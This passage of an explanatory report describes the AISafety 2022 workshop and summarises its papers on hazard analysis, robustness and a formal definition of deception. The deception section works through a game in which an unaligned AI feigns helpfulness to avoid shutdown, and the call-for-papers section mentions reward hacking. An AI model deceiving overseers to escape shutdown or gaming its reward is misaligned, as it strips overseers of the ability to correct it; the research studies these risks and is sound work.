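# AISafety 2022: the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety at IJCAI-ECAI 2022 in Vienna

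## The workshop: organisers, call for papers, programme and speakers

AISafety 2022 was a workshop on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), held in Vienna on 24 and 25 July 2022. It ran alongside IJCAI-ECAI 2022, which combined two large AI conferences: the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), then in its 31st edition, and its European counterpart (ECAI), in its 25th. Eight people organised the workshop and edited its papers. Pedroza, Chen and colleagues (2022), *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022 (AISafety 2022)*, is volume 3215 of CEUR Workshop Proceedings (CEUR-WS), which publishes computer science workshop proceedings free online.

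According to IJCAI (2021), its conference series began in Washington, D.C., in 1969 and is the longest-running major series covering the whole of AI. A workshop is a small meeting attached to a larger conference, with its own organisers and usually its own call for papers and reviewers. In its invitation to propose workshops for 2026, IJCAI describes their purpose as structured discussion of specialised technical topics.

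Workshop papers tend to report earlier or narrower work than conference papers do. In IJCAI's *Accepted Workshops*, the official list for 2022, the organisers of a workshop on automated negotiation offered a place to researchers whose results were too specialised or too preliminary for the main conference. AISafety's organisers welcomed papers that IJCAI-ECAI had rejected. This is a reason to put less weight on any single experiment from such a volume, though it doesn't make a workshop paper wrong.

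The same list has 33 workshops, including AISafety (number W18) and several on related topics. Three of these dealt with the adverse impacts of AI, explainable AI, and the verification of autonomous robots. Another, Safe RL, dealt with safe reinforcement learning, which means training a system by trial and error while keeping it away from dangerous actions. The AISafety papers were therefore only part of the work on AI safety presented in Vienna.

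### Two kinds of safety research

The word "safety" covers two lines of work that grew up largely apart, and the organisers invited both.

Safety engineering is the practice of finding how a system could cause harm and showing that the risk is acceptably low. Engineers did this for aircraft, railways and chemical plants long before cars used neural networks. They start with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a particular machine could cause harm in a particular setting, along with the causes and remedies. They judge how severe each harm would be and how often it might happen, and add safeguards until the remaining risk is tolerable. They then set out the argument and evidence for a regulator or customer to examine.

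Much of this depends on being able to write down what each part is supposed to do. Engineers can do that for a braking controller, but nobody can fully describe a pedestrian for a program that has learned to recognise them from a million photographs, so the photographs have to serve as the specification. Engineers call a machine with at least one such learned part a learning-enabled system. The AISafety organisers judged the foundations of traditional safety engineering "inadequate" for such systems in their call for papers, at least where the systems act in the physical world with increasing autonomy.

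Research on the goals of advanced AI starts from a different worry, that a very capable system could do great harm even when every part works as designed, if its objective leaves out something people care about. The system might also have a reason to resist being switched off, since it could not then finish its task. Much of this research concerns machines that did not exist in 2022, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could handle most of the intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers therefore relied heavily on argument, formal models and small artificial environments.

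Evidence that settles a question in one field is often little use in the other. A safety engineer can find out how often a car's camera system will miss a child at dusk by counting the misses. Whether an agent would let its operators correct it depends on its incentives, and a low error rate on photographs is not evidence about those. The organisers still thought the two fields were connected, and wrote that people working on present-day systems must also consider the link to more capable future ones.

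### The series and its editions

AISafety 2022 was the fourth edition of the workshop. The bibliography dblp lists three earlier ones under *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety)*. This agrees with the organisers' own numbering, as Espinoza, McDermid and colleagues (2020) call the 2020 edition the "Second Workshop" in *The IJCAI-PRICAI-20 workshop on artificial intelligence safety (AISafety 2020)*.

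| Edition | Place and date | CEUR-WS volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Macao, 11–12 August 2019 | 2419 |
| 2020 | Online, January 2021 | 2640 |
| 2021 | Online, 19–20 August 2021 | 2916 |
| 2022 | Vienna, 24–25 July 2022 | 3215 |

It was also the first edition since 2019 to meet in person. The title page of Espinoza, McDermid and colleagues (2020), *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2020*, gives the 2020 edition's place and date as Yokohama, January 2021, but CEUR-WS published the volume before the event, on 16 July 2020. The pandemic had by then forced the conference out of its original July slot, and according to IJCAI the whole conference eventually moved online. Espinoza, Pedroza and colleagues (2021), in *The IJCAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2021)*, describe the following year's workshop as "virtually held".

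The abstract of the organisers' preface, *The IJCAI-ECAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pedroza, Chen and colleagues, 2022), gives the place as Vienna and has no such phrase. In *What's coming up at IJCAI-ECAI 2022?*, Smith (2022) described the conference as a whole as primarily in person, with an online component, so some of the workshop's participants may have joined remotely.

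AISafety 2022 is easy to confuse with SafeAI 2022, a sister workshop at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which ran online on 28 February and 1 March 2022. The SafeAI papers are in volume 3087, Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022), *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022 (SafeAI 2022)*. The Vienna volume has the same title except for the abbreviation in brackets. All eight organisers of AISafety 2022 also edited the SafeAI volume, together with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The volume number distinguishes the two in references to the "Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022".

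The two workshops had been linked for some time. AI Safety Landscape (2020), an initiative to agree on the scope of the field and how to divide it up, held its open meetings alongside both. Its first meeting was at IJCAI in 2019, and the 2020 edition of AISafety included a session dedicated to the initiative. Its organisers presumably considered the scope of the field unsettled, which is consistent with the breadth of the 2022 call.

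### The organisers

Gabriel Pedroza, whose name comes first on the 2022 volume, worked at CEA LIST, a research institute of the French atomic energy commission. The other seven were:

- Xin Cynthia Chen, University of Hong Kong
- José Hernández-Orallo, Universitat Politècnica de València, Spain
- Xiaowei Huang, University of Liverpool, United Kingdom
- Huáscar Espinoza, KDT JU, Belgium, a partnership through which the European Union and industry fund research on electronics
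- Richard Mallah, Future of Life Institute, United States, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from advanced technology
- John McDermid, University of York, United Kingdom
- Mauricio Castillo-Effen, Lockheed Martin, United States, an aerospace and defence company

Five of the eight organisers (Espinoza, Huang, Chen, Hernández-Orallo and Mallah) had co-edited the first volume, *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Yu and colleagues, 2019). McDermid and Castillo-Effen joined for 2020 and Pedroza for 2021. The organisers' employers tend to be in industries such as aerospace, atomic energy and electronics, where a faulty component can kill people or cost a great deal. The Future of Life Institute is the only one that outsiders would associate mainly with the long-term risks of AI.

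### The call for papers

The organisers opened the call for papers with nine guiding questions. Several concern safety engineering: how to build trustworthy software architectures around AI, where existing assurance methods fall short, what industry has learned, and how to make the interaction between people and automated decision systems safe. Others are about measurement, including "How to evaluate AI safety?" One question, more relevant to advanced AI, is about how a system's capability and generality (roughly, how much it can do and over how wide a range of tasks) affect the level of risk, and what trade-offs with performance are available.

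IJCAI's list of workshops includes a tenth question, on whether engineers need to specify "bounded morality" to make systems more ethically aligned. The organisers did not define the phrase there, but it presumably means a limited set of moral constraints for a particular system rather than a complete ethical theory.

After the questions, the call listed 18 topics covering both kinds of safety research. The engineering topics included certification, in which an independent body confirms that a product meets a safety standard, and verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification was the right one for the job. The organisers wanted verification and validation to be continuous, which makes sense for software that changes after its release. Another topic was runtime monitoring, which means watching a system while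 it operates so that something can step in when it goes wrong.

The organisers took the topics of corrigibility and reward hacking from research on advanced AI. A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down without resisting. Reward hacking happens when a system scores well on the measure it was trained to maximise without doing what its designers wanted. A standard example is a cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no dirt and learns to cover its camera. AGI safety was listed as a separate topic.

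A few entries combine the two vocabularies. "Human-in-the-loop and the scalable oversight problem" pairs a familiar design, in which a person approves or corrects a machine's decisions, with the question of how that could work once the machine's output is too plentiful or too difficult for a person to check. Another entry covers a concern both communities share, distributional shift, in which the data a system meets in use differ from the data it learned from. A detector trained only on dry roads may fail in snow, and an agent that behaved well in training may behave differently in a new setting.

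Authors could submit in three forms:

- a full technical paper of six to eight pages
- a short position paper of four to six pages, which argues for a view
- a proposal for a technical talk, in the form of an abstract of up to one page with a short biography of the speaker and no paper

Since the talks needed no paper, the programme in Vienna may have been fuller than the published volume.

Two or three members of the programme committee were to read each paper. Review was single-blind, so reviewers could see authors' names but stayed anonymous themselves, though authors could also submit anonymously. Anyone submitting a paper that IJCAI-ECAI had rejected could attach the earlier reviews.

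Abstracts were due on 13 May 2022 and papers on 20 May. The organisers promised decisions by 3 June, which left the reviewers two weeks. Final versions were due by 17 June, five weeks before the workshop on 24 and 25 July, so the schedule made no provision for authors to revise their papers in response to the discussion in Vienna. Chen sent the volume to CEUR-WS on 2 August, and it came out on 15 September.

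### Programme and speakers

The volume has six sessions:

1. AI Ethics: Fairness, Bias, and Accountability
2. Short Presentations - Safety Assessment of AI-enabled systems
3. Machine Learning for Safety-critical AI
4. Short Presentations - ML Robustness, Criticality and Uncertainty
5. AI Robustness, Generative Models and Adversarial Learning
6. AI Accuracy, Diversity, Causality and Optimization

Some of the terms used here recur throughout the papers. Machine learning (ML) is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of several classes. For example, it might label a picture of a road sign "stop" or "give way". An object detector labels the objects in an image and also locates them by drawing a box around each one. This is harder and allows more kinds of error. The detector can miss a cyclist, detect one who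 isn't there, or draw the box in the wrong place.

Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when its inputs are disturbed, whether by chance, as with rain on the lens, or on purpose. Adversarial learning deals with deliberate disturbances, where an attacker alters an image, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong. A model that stays accurate in rain may still be easy to attack this way. The "uncertainty" in the fourth session's title refers to a model's estimate of how likely its output is to be wrong. That estimate is useful only if it rises when the model makes mistakes.

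None of the six titles mentions AGI, corrigibility or reward hacking. Titles are thin evidence, since a paper on any of these could sit under "accountability", but the 2021 workshop had a similar lean. dblp lists 18 papers in *AISafety@IJCAI 2021*, and robustness, perception and certification make up three of the four main sessions. The seven posters include Roman Yampolskiy's *Uncontrollability of Artificial Intelligence* and a paper by James Miller and colleagues on chess as a testing ground for "oracle" AI, a proposed kind of system that only answers questions. The call covered these subjects as well as engineering, but engineers seem to have answered it in greater numbers.

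The contents list of volume 3215, the call for papers and IJCAI's listing include no invited speakers, panels, best paper award or submission figures for Vienna, so those details remain unconfirmed. Speakers at the sister workshop, SafeAI, are easily mistaken for speakers at AISafety. For example, Roel Dobbe of TU Delft gave a 2022 invited talk on system safety and the governance of AI at SafeAI's online event on 1 March, according to SafeAI's published programme.

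The Vienna sessions probably followed a similar format to those at SafeAI 2022 and AISafety 2024, which had the same organisers and took place before and after Vienna respectively. At SafeAI, the organisers appointed discussants for the papers and held debate panels. At AISafety 2024, each presenter had ten minutes, a discussant critically reviewed the session's papers, and a plenary debate followed.

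### What became of the series

In 2023 AISafety merged with Safe RL, which had been a separate workshop in Vienna. The organisers said that the two committees expected the joint event to have a more compelling programme, although each workshop kept its own committee and handled its own submissions. The joint workshop met in Macao on 21 and 22 August. Its proceedings, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Safe Reinforcement Learning 2023* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023), have 14 editors, including all eight organisers from 2022.

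The 2024 edition lasted one day, 4 August, in Jeju, South Korea. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)*, report 11 submissions and eight accepted papers, compared with 18 papers in 2021. The organisers kept the guiding questions of 2022, including the one on "bounded morality", and added one about safeguarding generative AI and large language models. The keynotes were on engineering topics, with Konstantin Dmitriev speaking on the certification of machine learning in aviation and Loïc Cantat on the research programme Confiance.ai. The organisers also announced a particular focus on reinforcement learning, but none of the eight accepted papers has it in its title. AISafety is not on IJCAI's published list of workshops for 2025.

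In the 2022 call, the organisers wrote that they were planning a special issue of a journal after the workshop. There is no sign that it appeared. SafeAI's call for its 2021 workshop contains the same sentence, word for word, which suggests a recurring hope rather than an agreement with a particular journal.

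## Papers that propose frameworks, hazard analyses and definitions

Three of the Vienna papers rely on argument and worked examples and report no measurements. Each aims to make a loose idea (a value such as privacy, a hazard, or deception) precise enough that someone could check a particular system against it. A worked example shows that a method can produce an answer, but not that the answer is right or that other people using the method would reach the same one.

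### RAIN: from a value to a requirement

By 2022 there were many ethical guidelines for AI, such as the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which cover privacy, robustness and transparency. *Let it RAIN for Social Good* (2022), by Brännström, Theodorou and Dignum, argues that such documents are often too abstract to apply to a given product, and that where they are specific, they may raise problems the product doesn't have. Developers who want to behave well have no clear way to turn a principle like privacy into a design decision. Experts can work out how, but not everyone has access to them, and the paper warns that the places with the fewest experts could get the least protection. It also cites research suggesting that AI could hold back 59 of the targets in the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

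The Responsible Norms (RAIN) framework builds on statements of the form "X counts as Y in context Z". For instance, sending a voice recording to a company's server might count as a breach of privacy in someone's bedroom but not in a radio studio. An earlier method called the Glass Box, which Dignum and a colleague published at the first AISafety workshop in 2019, already used such statements to turn values into testable requirements, but experts had to redo the interpretation for every new application. RAIN is meant to let them do that work once and store it in a graph that other people can reuse.

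The basic unit of the graph is a norm, which states that a certain feature of a system threatens a certain value for a certain group of people. A team builds the graph from a policy document as follows:

1. Break each broad value into single concerns. The European guidelines' "privacy" becomes the right to privacy, data protection and data governance.
2. List the groups of people that the policy mentions, such as end users and developers.
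3. For each problem the policy raises, record the value under threat, the people affected, and the feature that must be present for the problem to arise.
4. Add features that the policy doesn't mention, go through every combination of feature, value and group, and write a new norm wherever there is a threat.

For each norm, the team then sets requirements that would remove the threat. To assess a product, someone lists its features to identify the relevant norms, then checks only those norms' requirements.

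In the paper's example, a public body is considering buying a voice-controlled home system for elderly care. The system handles personal data, talks in a human-like way, can operate a stove, and sends data away for remote processing. Its users are vulnerable, and remote processing threatens their privacy, so the assessor has to check whether the task requires it. It doesn't; the supplier is using it to collect marketing data. The system therefore fails on privacy and the buyer rejects it, even though it scores well on national safety standards. The developer could fix this by processing the recordings in the home, which Brännström and colleagues call "a concrete technical and business problem, not an abstract ethical concern".

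Each value gets the worst score of any norm under it, so a supplier can't make up for a serious privacy failure with good marks on minor points.

The example is invented, but it shows that a buyer could trace a rejection from the failed requirement back to the value behind it, which would be useful in a dispute with a supplier. It is much less clear that two teams would build the same graph. The paper claims that its formal notation makes the requirements reproducible, but the notation only records what people have already decided about which features threaten which values. Going through the combinations also takes imagination and time, since 20 features, ten values and four groups make 800 of them. The test of completeness also depends on what the team notices. A graph "covers" a policy or a type of product when running the procedure again adds nothing, so a team that consistently overlooks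 a threat would easily pass.

An obvious test of RAIN would be to give several teams the same policy and product and compare their graphs. Brännström and colleagues left field testing to future work, and published applications or criticisms of RAIN are hard to find. The problem remained in 2025, when *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms* described the best-known guidelines and assessment tools as still "high-level" and proposed another mapping, from what each part of a system does to the principles behind the European Union's AI Act.

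### HILLS: hazard analysis for trained components

Unlike RAIN, which starts from a value and works towards the machine, hazard analysis starts from the machine. A standard method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which engineers developed for chemical plants and have used for about 50 years. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts it to systems with machine-learned components.

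In an ordinary HAZOP, a team that knows the plant well divides it into "nodes" that each have a function, such as a pipe that feeds a reactor. The team takes an attribute of the node, such as flow, and combines it with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "part of" and "early". "No flow" and "more flow" are deviations from what the designers intended. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what harm could follow, and what would prevent or reduce that harm. The guide words are meant to make the team consider failures that it would otherwise overlook.

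This method is hard to apply to trained components. A neural network doesn't divide neatly into parts with obvious functions. Guide words such as "more" originally described quantities of a chemical, and nobody had established that they would reveal how a trained model fails. A photograph mislabelled months earlier may also cause a failure, and a diagram of the finished machine doesn't include the labelling step.

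HAZOP assumes that problems arise only when a system deviates from its design intent, but a trained component has no complete specification to deviate from.

Qi and colleagues call their method HILLS. It splits the analysis into three levels, and the team carries out a HAZOP on each.

| Level | What the team examines | Example of a node | Example of a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Hardware, software and the data passing between them | Data transmission | No action |
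| Machine-learning lifecycle | How people collect and label data, and train and deploy the model | Labelling | Wrong label |
| Inside the model | Layers of the network, or blocks of layers | Feature extraction | Wrong extraction |

Problems on the two lower levels are "latent hazards", because a bad label causes no harm until a machine acts on it. Some of the old guide words have new meanings. For example, "less" now refers to too little data. Five guide words are new: wrong, invalid, incomplete, incapable and perturbed. "Perturbed" covers deliberate attacks, such as contaminating the training data.

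The case study is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object detector to find a dock and park itself. One of the hazards is an "erratic trajectory", in which the vehicle moves into an unsafe area. For this hazard, the node is the flow of data from the camera to the classifier, and the deviation is "no action", meaning the vehicle does nothing and the current pushes it off course. The cause is a temporary loss of sensor data. The three proposed remedies are to add an acoustic guidance system as a second way of sensing, to map the route in advance, and to keep the greatest safe distance whenever the vehicle is uncertain.

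An ordinary HAZOP would probably have found all of that. The new levels matter more for another possible cause of a crash, misclassification. At the system level, the team can note that the detector might mistake one object for another, but some of the remedies depend on how it was trained. At the lifecycle level, the deviation "wrong label" leads to low accuracy, and the cause is human error in labelling. The remedies are to check the labels and to keep the classifier's reliability on critical objects above a threshold X, which the authors don't specify. Inside the model, the fault may lie in a setting chosen before training, and the authors suggest using explainable-AI tools to find the layer responsible.

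The links between levels are the weakest part of the method. Qi and colleagues suggest using shared guide words as a clue. For example, a team that sees "no" in both "no localisation" on the lifecycle level and "no action" on the system level would ask whether the two are connected. They concede that the choice of guide words is subjective and that the rule works only in the ideal case, where a team has used identical words. They also sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes and effects by probabilities, but its probabilities are only illustrative.

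They also say that a team can stop before examining the inside of the model if it has already found and dealt with every hazard on the other levels. It is hard to see how a team could know it had found every hazard, since the lower levels were added because the top one doesn't reveal everything.

The case study shows that HILLS produces entries about data, labels and attacks that a system-level table would lack. The authors didn't test whether the method finds more real hazards than an ordinary HAZOP with a machine-learning specialist in the room. They could have had two teams analyse the same vehicle, one using each method, or compared their tables with a log of the vehicle's actual failures.

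The closest thing to an application comes from the same project and some of the same people. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents an analysis of a simulated underwater vehicle that begins with an extension of HAZOP, probably HILLS. The results are turned into fault trees, which show how failures of single components combine into an accident. An engineer can then use a tolerable accident probability to derive a tolerable misclassification rate, which is one way to quantify X. Dong and colleagues define that rate as the probability that the classifier gets its next input wrong, with each input weighted by how often the vehicle will meet it in use. They acknowledge that no accepted standard yet specifies how safe such a system must be overall, and they suggest average human performance as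 a benchmark.

Qi then studied a rival method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control actions. The HILLS paper had described HAZOP as easier to carry out and explain than STPA. According to the abstract of *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), without a systematic review it is unclear how effective the various adaptations of STPA are or how widely they apply. It is also unclear how effective HILLS is or how widely it applies.

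The effort required may be a bigger obstacle. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) report that developers of products with machine learning rarely adopt systematic hazard analysis, citing the experienced experts and long hours it requires. They propose letting large language models do part of an STPA under human supervision. Developers would presumably be even less willing to adopt a method that requires up to three analyses instead of one.

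Guide words are still used to analyse robots. *EHAZOP* (2024) uses them to look for ethical hazards in an assistive robot, for example by asking what would happen if a function had less autonomy than the user expects. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies a software version of HAZOP to a breast-screening robot, and warns that the results depend on how creatively the analysts think. The results of HILLS depend on this too, as do those of RAIN when a team searches its combinations for threats.

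### Deception as an incentive

A mathematical definition makes proof possible, which neither of those methods does. In *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) set out to define when one agent has an incentive to deceive another. Theirs is the only one of the three papers that belongs to research on the goals of advanced AI. Because people disagree about whether machines have beliefs and intentions, they based their definition on behaviour alone.

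They use a causal game, a diagram of a situation with several players. It shows chance events, the players' decisions and their payoffs. Arrows show how these depend on each other and what each player can see before deciding. A policy is a player's rule for choosing an action based on what they see. The players are at a Nash equilibrium when none of them could do better by changing their own policy while the others keep theirs.

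In their main example, an AI is either aligned with a human overseer's preferences (V = 1) or not (V = −1), with equal odds, and only the AI knows which. The AI chooses to help people (A = 1) or not (A = −1). The human sees that choice, then leaves the AI running (H = 1) or shuts it down (H = −1). The AI's payoff is V × A + 10 × H, so staying on counts ten times as much as acting according to its type. The human's payoff is V × H, which is 1 for leaving an aligned AI on or shutting an unaligned one down, and −1 otherwise.

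| AI's type and action | AI's payoff if left on | AI's payoff if shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, helps | 11 | −9 |
| Aligned, doesn't help | 9 | −11 |
| Unaligned, helps | 9 | −11 |
| Unaligned, doesn't help | 11 | −9 |

If the AI naively helps only when it is aligned, the human's best response is to shut down any AI that doesn't help. An unaligned AI then gets −9 if it doesn't help and 9 if it does. The AI's best reply is therefore to help whether or not it is aligned, which raises its average payoff from 1 to 10. The human never shuts it down, and the two policies form an equilibrium.

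Three definitions build on one another from here:

- The AI has an incentive to influence the human's decision if some policy that serves the AI less well would have changed that decision, however the human best responded to it.
- It has an incentive to signal its type if it has an incentive to influence the decision, but would have none in an altered game where the human could see the type directly.
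- It has an incentive to deceive the human about its type if it has an incentive to signal it, and the human acts differently from how they would have acted after seeing the truth.

The shutdown game meets all three. Under the naive policy the human would shut the AI down half the time, but at the equilibrium the human never does, so the AI has an incentive to influence the decision. If the human could see the AI's type, they would shut down every unaligned AI whatever it did, and the AI would lose this incentive. The AI's influence therefore works only through what the human knows about its type. Since the human would have acted differently if they had known the type, the AI has an incentive to deceive. The human's average payoff is 0, but it would be 1 if they knew the AI's type.

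The equilibrium in this example depends on how the human breaks a tie. If the AI always helps, the human learns nothing from watching it. Since aligned and unaligned AIs are equally likely, leaving it on and shutting it down are both worth 0 on average, and the human happens to leave it on. If unaligned AIs were even slightly more common than aligned ones, the human would do better to shut down every AI, and this equilibrium would disappear. This problem comes from the numbers in the example and doesn't affect the definitions.

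Ward and colleagues also proved that no agent has an incentive to deceive another about something the other can observe. They proved too that if the AI affects the human's payoff only through the human's own decision, a truthful AI is best for the human. These results hold for every game that fits the assumptions. To apply them to a real system, somebody would have to draw the right diagram and know the payoffs, and the system would have to have learned a best response, which training doesn't guarantee.

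The definition is also very broad, which the paper describes as both a strength and a weakness. In another example, a human needs to know whether a diamond is still in a vault. The AI is rewarded for accuracy, so it answers in coordinates too precise for the human to understand. Under the 2022 definition it has an incentive to deceive, although it gains nothing from the human's confusion. Many people would call this bad communication. In a third example, the definition can also attribute this incentive to an AI that blocks an intelligence report it has never read.

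Ward and colleagues published the paper again at a workshop on causality in Haifa a week after Vienna, and by the following May they had replaced the definition. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, say that one agent deceives another about a statement if:

- it intends to bring about the other's decision
- the other believes the statement, and the statement is false
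- it does not believe the statement itself.

The definitions of belief and intention are still based on behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement was true, and would have acted differently if it had known the statement was false. It intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, meaning that it would have chosen differently if the effect had been guaranteed whatever it did.

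The new example is a war game in which a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and an opponent wants to attack only a weak one. The defender gets 2 for avoiding attack and 1 for acting according to its type, which for a weak defender means retreating. A weak defender bluffs by standing its ground, because it then avoids attack and gets 2, whereas if it retreated it would be attacked and get only 1. The opponent does better to hold off because the defender is probably strong, so there is no tie this time.

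The new conditions exclude honest mistakes, such as a tennis umpire making a wrong call in good faith. They also seem to exclude the diamond case, because the AI there would give the same coordinates whatever the human did with them. However, the authors acknowledge that behaviour may not reveal an agent's beliefs and intentions. In 2022 they had also pointed out that a standard based on an agent's own beliefs is easier to evade, since a system could meet it by manipulating what it believes.

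At least one paper, co-written by Ward, has tested the 2023 definition in practice. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) wrote a program that checks a policy for deception in every possible state of a game, and used it to reject deceptive policies during training. They compared this with a method that prevents the AI from influencing the other player while it trains. In the war game, both methods produced an honest agent. In a second game, where the AI could earn something only by influencing the other player, the agent without influence learned nothing, while the program's checks led to the best honest policy. Sahbane and colleagues call both games "simplistic", and anyone could solve them by hand. Checking every state would quickly become impractical in larger games.

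By 2025 and 2026, research on deception had largely moved from small games to large language models. Researchers were testing whether the models hide their actions from the people overseeing them, but still had no dependable way to detect or prevent deception.

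## Experiments that measure how vision systems fail

One remedy in the HILLS case study is to keep a classifier's reliability above a threshold X, which requires first measuring how the classifier fails. Four of the Vienna papers report such experiments. One team added random noise to the inputs, and another searched for failures with generated images. A third team, which included engineers from the carmaker Opel, re-scored pedestrian detectors on existing street photographs, and a fourth attacked a detector. The results date from 2022 and are often for models that were already several years old.

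### Random noise and the distance between classes

European law on machinery requires manufacturers to assess how likely a harmful event is and how severe it would be. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) wanted to provide the likelihood assessment for classifiers. Three of the four authors worked at Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. They studied only accidental disturbances, called corruptions, and left deliberate attacks to security specialists.

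The usual test adds noise to the test data and counts how many answers are still right. The tester has to decide how much noise is fair, since a photograph of a cat no longer shows a cat if there is too much. Siedel and colleagues based the amount on the smallest distance in the data between two examples of different classes, which they called 2r. If noise moves no example by more than r, examples from different classes can't end up in the same place, so a perfect classifier could still get them all right. The idea comes from Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), who proved in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when the classes are separated in this way.

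The resulting score, minimal separation corruption robustness (MSCR), is the relative change in accuracy when the test data carry noise of up to r:

MSCR = (accuracy with noise − clean accuracy) / clean accuracy

In an invented example, a machine sorts five metal pins by length. Those of 1, 2 and 4 mm are "short", and those of 6 and 8 mm are "long". The closest pins from different classes are 4 and 6 mm long, so 2r is 2 mm, and the noise shifts each measurement by up to 1 mm either way. The classifier is a cut-off length.

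| Cut-off | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy with noise | MSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 mm | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 5.5 mm | 100% | 95% | −5% |
| 6.2 mm | 80% | 88% | +10% |

With the cut-off at 5.5 mm, noise can make the machine misclassify only the 6 mm pin. That pin's noisy measurements run from 5 to 7 mm and a quarter of them fall below the cut-off, so the machine gets an average of 4.75 pins out of five right. With the cut-off at 6.2 mm, the machine gets the same pin wrong without noise, but noise corrects the mistake 40% of the time.

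The worst classifier in the table therefore has the highest MSCR. The results were similar on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, where r was 0.106 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 27 of the 255 brightness steps in every pixel. Siedel and colleagues trained a neural network with different amounts of noise, 20 times per amount, and averaged the results.

| Maximum training noise | Clean accuracy | MSCR |
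|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | −35.4% |
| 0.05 | 90.4% | −7.3% |
| 0.07 | 88.6% | −0.4% |
| 0.15 | 82.0% | +2.7% |

The score rises with training noise, as a robustness measure should, but anyone choosing between models also has to consider their accuracy on clean data.

On a simple artificial data set with 4,674 points and two classes, Siedel and colleagues found that a moderate amount of training noise made a classifier more robust and cut its error on clean data from 0.47% to 0.22%. This is a counterexample to the argument some researchers had made that robustness inevitably reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best average gain in clean accuracy was only a quarter of a percentage point, and Siedel and colleagues say that 20 runs were too few to establish it.

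They also admit that accuracy didn't drop sharply at r, and that robustness rose with training noise at other noise levels too. Nor did r indicate how much noise to train with, as the best amount was nearly twice r on the artificial data and about a tenth of r on CIFAR-10. Where engineers know which disturbances a product will meet, the authors recommend testing with those. Because r depends on a single pair of examples, one wrong label could shrink the noise to almost nothing. A follow-up, *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023), sets a minimum requirement using noise that people can barely see.

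### Searching for failures with generated images

A classifier's accuracy doesn't show which images it gets wrong. In *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022) looked for the visual features that cause the errors. They used StyleGAN2, a program that learns from a set of images to generate new ones. It generates each image from a long list of numbers, many of which each control a single recognisable feature, such as the thickness of a line.

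They calculated how much a small change to each number would lower the classifier's score for the correct class, averaged this over many images, and ranked the numbers by effect. They then took an average image of each class and changed one influential number until the classifier's confidence in the correct class fell to 50%. They call the result a corner case.

They tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after adding blur and noise to half of the images. The classifier was a small neural network with 97% accuracy on the test data. Of the ten most influential numbers, three added noise, three distorted the digit's shape, three hid part of it and one made it fainter. The standard corruption tests of the time applied filters such as blur to a finished picture, and these filters can't bend the stroke of a 4. The method also showed that 3 and 9 were easier to disrupt than 0 and 7.

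Some of the corner cases for the digit 3 had come to resemble an 8, a 1 or a 5, and it is debatable whether these are failures. If the generated image is actually an 8, the classifier is correct to label it as one. Having people label the corner cases would settle which ones are failures.

Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only generated images. To apply the method to a real photograph, they would first have to find the list of numbers that reproduces it. They also changed one number at a time, so they could have missed failures that require two changes at once. MNIST is one of the easiest image classification datasets, and a street scene has far more features that can vary. In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (2024), Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues switched to generators that work from written descriptions,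 so an engineer can read the conditions for a failure in words instead of interpreting a distorted picture.

### Which missed pedestrians matter

Researchers usually compare pedestrian detectors on CityPersons, a set of street photographs with a box marked around each pedestrian. A detector attaches a confidence to each box it draws, and its users ignore boxes below some threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate, which is the share of pedestrians the detector fails to find, but produces more false alarms. The standard score averages the miss rate (MR) over nine thresholds, which correspond to between 0.01 and 1 false alarms per image:

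log-average miss rate = exp(average of log MR over the nine thresholds)

Evaluations of pedestrian detectors normally cover only "reasonable" pedestrians, those at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022) objected that this rule can leave out someone standing right in front of the car, and that most of the people it includes are far away.

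They kept the formula but applied it to pedestrians in the foreground, whom they defined as clearly visible and within the car's emergency braking distance:

distance = 2 m + 4 m + v²/(2μg) + v × t

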